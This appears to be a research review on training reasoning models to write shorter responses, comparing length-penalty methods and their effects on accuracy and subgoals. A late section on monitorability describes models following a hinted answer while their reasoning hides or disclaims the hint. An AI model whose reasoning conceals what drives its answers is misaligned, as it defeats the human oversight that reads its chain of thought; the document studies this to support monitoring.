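Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, likewise conclude that the content of the reasoning matters, not its length.

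When Zhou and colleagues trained the base version of the model without a length reward, responses first became shorter, as the model stopped producing HTML code, and then grew while accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 31.4% to 59.5%. One response contained an "aha moment", in which the model wrote "But wait!" and reconsidered where a bed was. But the instruction-tuned model, with its short and generic reasoning, still scored 6.5 points higher. It started from a much better position, but its result shows that these spatial questions didn't require long reasoning.

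## Can responses be shortened without losing the ability to decompose problems?

Shortening a model's responses tests whether it needed to write the removed text. If accuracy holds, the model didn't need that text for the problems tested. Accuracy nearly held on MATH500 when researchers penalized text after the final answer. A model may still split problems into parts after its responses are shortened, either in the remaining text or in calculations it no longer writes out. We can't distinguish these cases from accuracy alone, so the kind of text removed and the difficulty of the test problems also matter.

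### Ring-Zero's self-distillation

After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues shortened the trillion-parameter model's reasoning by training on an edited selection of its own solutions:

1. The trained model writes several solutions to each question.
2. The researchers keep the shortest solution with a right answer.
3. The model rereads that solution and filters out segments it judges redundant.
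4. The original base model, not the trained one, learns to imitate the edited solutions through ordinary fine-tuning.

The editing removed repeated checks and circular reasoning. It also compressed wordy sub-derivations, so it shortened the work on subgoals as well as the checking.

Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1% on AIME 2026, from 66.2% to 71.2% on the February 2026 HMMT problems, and from 59.3% to 63.8% on IMOAnswerBench. It rose at least as much on the two harder tests as on AIME, so the editing did not noticeably damage the model's ability to solve long problems.

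This doesn't show that shortening caused the gain, because two other changes could also have raised accuracy. The new model learned only from correct solutions, and restarting from the base model removed numerical mismatches that had built up between the training software and the software that generated responses. A cleaner test would be to train a second copy of the base model on correct solutions chosen at random and left unedited.

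Tang and colleagues also tested whether other models could learn from Ring-Zero's solutions. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 of these solutions. The models scored 5.8 and 4.5 points higher, respectively, than counterparts trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that Ring-Zero's solutions include the steps a weaker model needs, although Ring-Zero is also a stronger teacher, which may explain some of the gain.

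### How a length penalty can count against a right answer

Most methods shorten responses during reinforcement learning, by lowering the reward for long ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, describe a fault that appears when GRPO compares such rewards within a group. One common penalty gives wrong answers zero and right answers

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \bar{L}_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{right}}}\right),$$

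where $L$ is the response length, and $\bar{L}_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{right}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the group's right answers. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In their example, three of six responses are correct, and they are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. With $\alpha = 1$, their rewards are 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The average reward over all six responses is about 0.25, so the 4,000-token response has a negative advantage of −0.17. The update then makes every token in that correct response less likely, including those that set up and solve its subgoals.

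GRPO gives the long right answer a negative advantage because its reward is below the group average, even though half of the responses are wrong. This results as much from the size of the penalty as from the group comparison. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one of the settings that Li, Chen and colleagues tested, the long answer would receive a reward of 0.84 and have an advantage of +0.86.

A mild length penalty makes the advantage of a long correct answer negative mainly when nearly every answer in the group is correct, because the average reward is then close to the full reward. On a hard problem with few correct answers, even the long correct ones keep a positive advantage.

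Penalties that also apply to wrong answers can make training discourage a long right answer far more than short wrong ones. Li, Chen and colleagues calculated advantages for a group of ten responses using the reward from ShorterBetter, a method that penalizes every response for how far its length is from that of the shortest right answer. A right answer of 6,400 tokens had an advantage of −2.53, while two short wrong answers had −0.35 and −0.28.

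### DRPO

Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), the remedy from Li, Chen and colleagues, compares the lengths of right answers only with one another. Each right answer $o$ gets the weight

$$\omega(o) = \frac{\exp(r(o)/\lambda)}{\text{mean of } \exp(r/\lambda) \text{ over the right answers}}, \qquad r(o) = 1 - \frac{|o|}{C}.$$

$C$ is the maximum response length, and a smaller $\lambda$ favours short answers more strongly. The weights are positive and average 1, so length changes only how the reinforcement is divided among right answers. A separate term discourages wrong answers. If a hard problem has a single right answer in its group, that answer's weight is 1, whatever its length.

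The researchers applied DRPO to models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On average across four maths benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were 1,502 tokens long, compared with 3,053 after the same training without a length reward, and its accuracy was 2.6% lower. The conventional penalty described above shortened responses by 38% and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. On the primary-school problems of GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lowered its accuracy by 1.1%.

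### GR3

Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3) keeps GRPO's comparison but changes the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward $R$ by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar{L}}$$

$\bar{L}$ is the average length of all responses in the group, right or wrong. A wrong answer still earns zero, so the model can't gain reward by giving short wrong answers. With the value they chose for $\alpha$, 0.33, a right answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. The methods treat the example group as follows, with $C = 8{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ for DRPO:

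| Response | Advantage, no length term | Advantage, penalty with α = 1 | Advantage, GR3 | Weight, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.58 | +1.13 | 1.85 |
| Right, 2,500 tokens | +1.00 | +1.14 | +1.04 | 0.99 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | +1.00 | −0.17 | +0.81 | 0.15 |
| Each wrong answer (2,800 to 3,800 tokens) | −1.00 | −0.85 | −1.00 | Separate term |

GR3 can give a right answer a negative advantage. Suppose a group of 16 has 14 right answers and one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens each, plus a fifteenth right answer of 2,000 tokens. The long answer's advantage is −0.48. Li, Lou and colleagues argue that when nearly all answers are right, some long ones must get negative advantages however weak the penalty. Strictly, this holds only when all the answers are right. In this example, lowering the penalty strength $\alpha$ to 0.05 would give the long answer an advantage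 of +0.09.

GR3 chooses $\alpha$ so that a right answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage, and it discards groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. It therefore puts no pressure on the model to shorten its responses to problems it always solves, whereas the truncation method in *Anti-Length Shift* applies only to those problems.

In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate as its responses got shorter. The figures in brackets are average tokens per response:

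| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
| MATH500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |

Li, Lou and colleagues think GR3 beats GRPO because shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. The margins on AIME are small, given that one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR3 scored 41.6% to GRPO's 42.4% and used about a third fewer tokens. The safer conclusion is that the removed text contributed little to accuracy.

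Stronger pressure to shorten responses lowered accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.33 to 1 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened responses to AIME 2024 from 8,381 tokens to 6,316 and reduced accuracy from 45.2% to 34.9%. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 83.0%.

### Harder problems

The clearest evidence that models need more of their response text on hard problems comes from Li, Lou and colleagues, who trained a model with a penalty for responses over 4,000 tokens and compared it with ordinary GRPO. Responses became about three-quarters shorter on both AIME 2024 and MATH500, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points on AIME 2024, the harder benchmark (41.0% to 32.5%), and by only 0.7 on MATH500 (87.2% to 86.5%).

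DRPO's accuracy losses also grew with difficulty. Li, Chen and colleagues score each model by its relative reduction in length minus ten times its relative loss of accuracy. With the strongest length reward, the scores were positive on MATH500, but on the harder AIME they were −0.729 for the 1.5B model and −0.455 for the 7B model. If responses got no shorter, those scores would mean relative accuracy losses of 7.3% and 4.6%. If responses got 40% shorter, the losses would be 11.3% and 8.6%. The tests cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens, which should have favoured shorter ones.

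GR3's gains on AIME don't contradict this. Its developers allowed about 16,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing, and its AIME 2024 responses were only 28% shorter than GRPO's. It may be possible to cut a good deal of text from responses to hard problems before accuracy suffers, but less than from responses to easy ones.

A badly scaled penalty can instead lower accuracy on the easier problems. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained with the sigmoid penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about 41%, but accuracy on MATH500 fell to 60.5%. They attribute this drop to dividing by $s_{\text{right}}$. Right answers to an easy problem may differ in length by only about 20 tokens, and an answer 20 tokens longer than average is then penalized as much as one 2,000 tokens longer than average on a problem where lengths vary widely.

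GRPO's own division by the standard deviation probably made this worse, because it magnifies small differences in reward. It would also explain why accuracy on MATH500 fell to 76.0% even with $\alpha$ at 0.01.

In one of the failures, the shortened model did not decompose the problem, which asks for the result of rotating 7 + 2i by 90° counter-clockwise about the origin. A model can solve it by recognizing that the rotation means multiplying by i and then expanding the product, which gives −2 + 7i. The shortened model skipped the step of working out what to calculate. It wrote a single line that multiplied 7 by cos 90° and 2i by sin 90°, and answered −2i.

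Sampling many attempts is another way to check for lost ability. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at an AIME 2025 problem is right, for $k$ from 1 to 128. The results were nearly the same before and after compression, so the model could still find the same range of solutions. Li, Lou and colleagues found that single-attempt accuracy on the same benchmark fell slightly for this method's 7-billion-parameter model, from 39.4% to 36.3%.

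### Unfamiliar subjects

Shortening learned on mathematics doesn't always carry over to other subjects. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned to write less on maths shortened its responses most on familiar kinds of problem and hardly at all on code and science, where its accuracy held. Prompting a model to stay within a token budget shortened responses in every subject and noticeably reduced accuracy on science. A model that still reasons at length on unfamiliar problems avoids that loss, but its results there provide little evidence about whether shorter reasoning would have been enough.

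*ExpThink* (2026) reports that shorter reasoning carried over from maths to code and science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, its 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 16.0% to 25.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the improvement only brought the model up to chance and is not evidence that it could still break down hard science problems. The original model scored below chance, probably because many of its responses never reached a usable answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's 47.2% is more informative because it is well above chance.

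### Are subgoals lost along with checks?

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after roughly halving a model's responses. Their penalty charged more per token on problems the model usually solved. The average counts per response changed as follows:

| Kind of reasoning | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
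| Problem setup | 17.1 | 7.9 | −54% |
| Planning | 24.0 | 10.8 | −55% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | −62% |
| Verification | 7.1 | 2.4 | −66% |

The penalty reduced planning words roughly in line with length, and reduced verification and backtracking somewhat more. Words such as "first" and "then" count as planning here, but they also appear in restarts, so a response can have fewer of them without losing a distinct subgoal. The tests capped responses at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so they can't show whether accuracy would hold on problems that need longer solutions.

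Individual responses suggest that the main decomposition often survives shortening. Li, Lou and colleagues gave two models a question about a skater who faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The GR3 model divided by 360, found six full turns and a remainder of 90 degrees, converted the remainder to "east" and checked once. The GRPO model found the same remainder but kept questioning which way was right and never gave a final answer in the required format.

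In a more extreme case from the DRPO study, a model without a length reward used 4,497 tokens on a difficult problem and stated 19 answers, six of them wrong. With DRPO, it used 455 tokens and stated the correct answer twice.

Shortening responses can also change how a model divides a task. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Luc Feron and a co-researcher trained Qwen3-4B on maths with a penalty on long correct answers. They asked both the original and the penalized model to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one mistake. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had gone paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes.

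Checking word by word and checking paragraph by paragraph both split the task into parts, but the model couldn't reliably check a whole paragraph at once. It chose to work by paragraph at the start of its reasoning, so the length penalty affected its plan as well as how much it checked. When the researchers prompted it to go step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had kept that ability but used it less often. The difference in accuracy is roughly 2.3 standard errors, based on about 100 attempts per model, so it could be partly due to chance.

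Some subgoals may not need to appear in the text. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), a theoretical study of models that reason without writing out their steps, distinguishes reducible problems, where a model can easily reconstruct the relations between missing steps, from irreducible ones. In irreducible problems, later steps depend on the results of intermediate steps, and leaving out those intermediate steps makes the task much harder to learn. This distinction is compatible with the experiments on hard problems, though those experiments did not classify problems as reducible or irreducible.

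Word counts and single examples leave the main question open, because they do not compare the number of distinct subgoals before and after shortening.

### Can people still follow the reasoning?

People who monitor a model read its chain of thought for signs of what is driving its behaviour. A shorter chain of thought is quicker to read but may omit those signs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring works better when models think for longer, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer responses during training may limit the improvement in monitorability, even when it raises performance. Both results can hold because the first concerns how long a model thinks and the second concerns how developers trained it.

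Neither result directly shows what a length penalty does. Feron and his co-researcher tested its effect by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether its reasoning openly relied on the hint. Penalized models relied on it openly more often, and the rate rose as responses were shortened more. For the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after accounting for the change in response length.

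An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found the opposite, but it searched responses for words such as "professor". A model could mention the professor, write that it will reason independently, then follow the hint anyway, and its response would still pass that search. The disagreement therefore comes largely from how the studies define acknowledging a hint. The LessWrong result is encouraging for monitoring, but it covers only one kind of influence on short questions and doesn't test whether a reader could find an error in a long compressed proof.

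Tang and colleagues used a language model to judge which long mathematical solutions were easier to follow. No one appears to have tested whether human readers can still find the subgoals and spot a wrong step after a solution has been shortened.

### How laboratories control length

Developers have described several ways of controlling length. The reward for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, included a term that Li, Lou and colleagues give for right answers as

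$$0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest right answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5, before a weight that sets the strength of the term. Wrong answers can lose reward for length but can't gain any for brevity. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried this term in their own setup, training collapsed.

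Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with length adjustments relative to the group and extra bonuses for concise, high-quality responses. They object that such methods change the reward before GRPO compares responses, which can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. This matters most on open-ended tasks, where a reward model gives graded scores and responses often differ only slightly. On stored groups of responses, GR3 reversed 11.73% of advantages under graded rewards and 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to right or wrong.

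Their alternative computes advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus to shorter responses whose advantage is already positive, so length can never reverse the sign of an advantage. At about 30% compression, it kept 98% to 102% of the quality gained from training, compared with 68% to 76% for GR3 and NVIDIA's method. The tests covered instruction following, dialogue and creative writing, so they provide little evidence about multi-step problem solving.

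Penalizing length too early can suppress exploration, so Yuan, Xie and colleagues, in *Shorten After You're Right*, delay the penalty and apply it only to correct answers. Nohara and colleagues also raise this risk.

Other developers let users choose how much the model reasons. Ring-Zero has three trained budgets, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested whether lower effort makes gpt-oss reason more efficiently or just stop sooner. It compared finished low- and medium-effort responses with answers extracted from high-effort responses to the same questions, cut off at the same length. The finished responses were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

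Most of this advantage came from lower-effort responses finishing sooner. When neither response had finished by the 512-token cutoff, the differences between them were small and mixed. High effort could also reach higher final accuracy when it had time to finish. Lower effort is therefore useful under a deadline, but the results don't suggest that the model learns a consistently better way to divide the problem.

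Stating a length limit in the prompt gave much weaker control. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens, which shortened its reasoning by 12–17%. But when they raised the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925.
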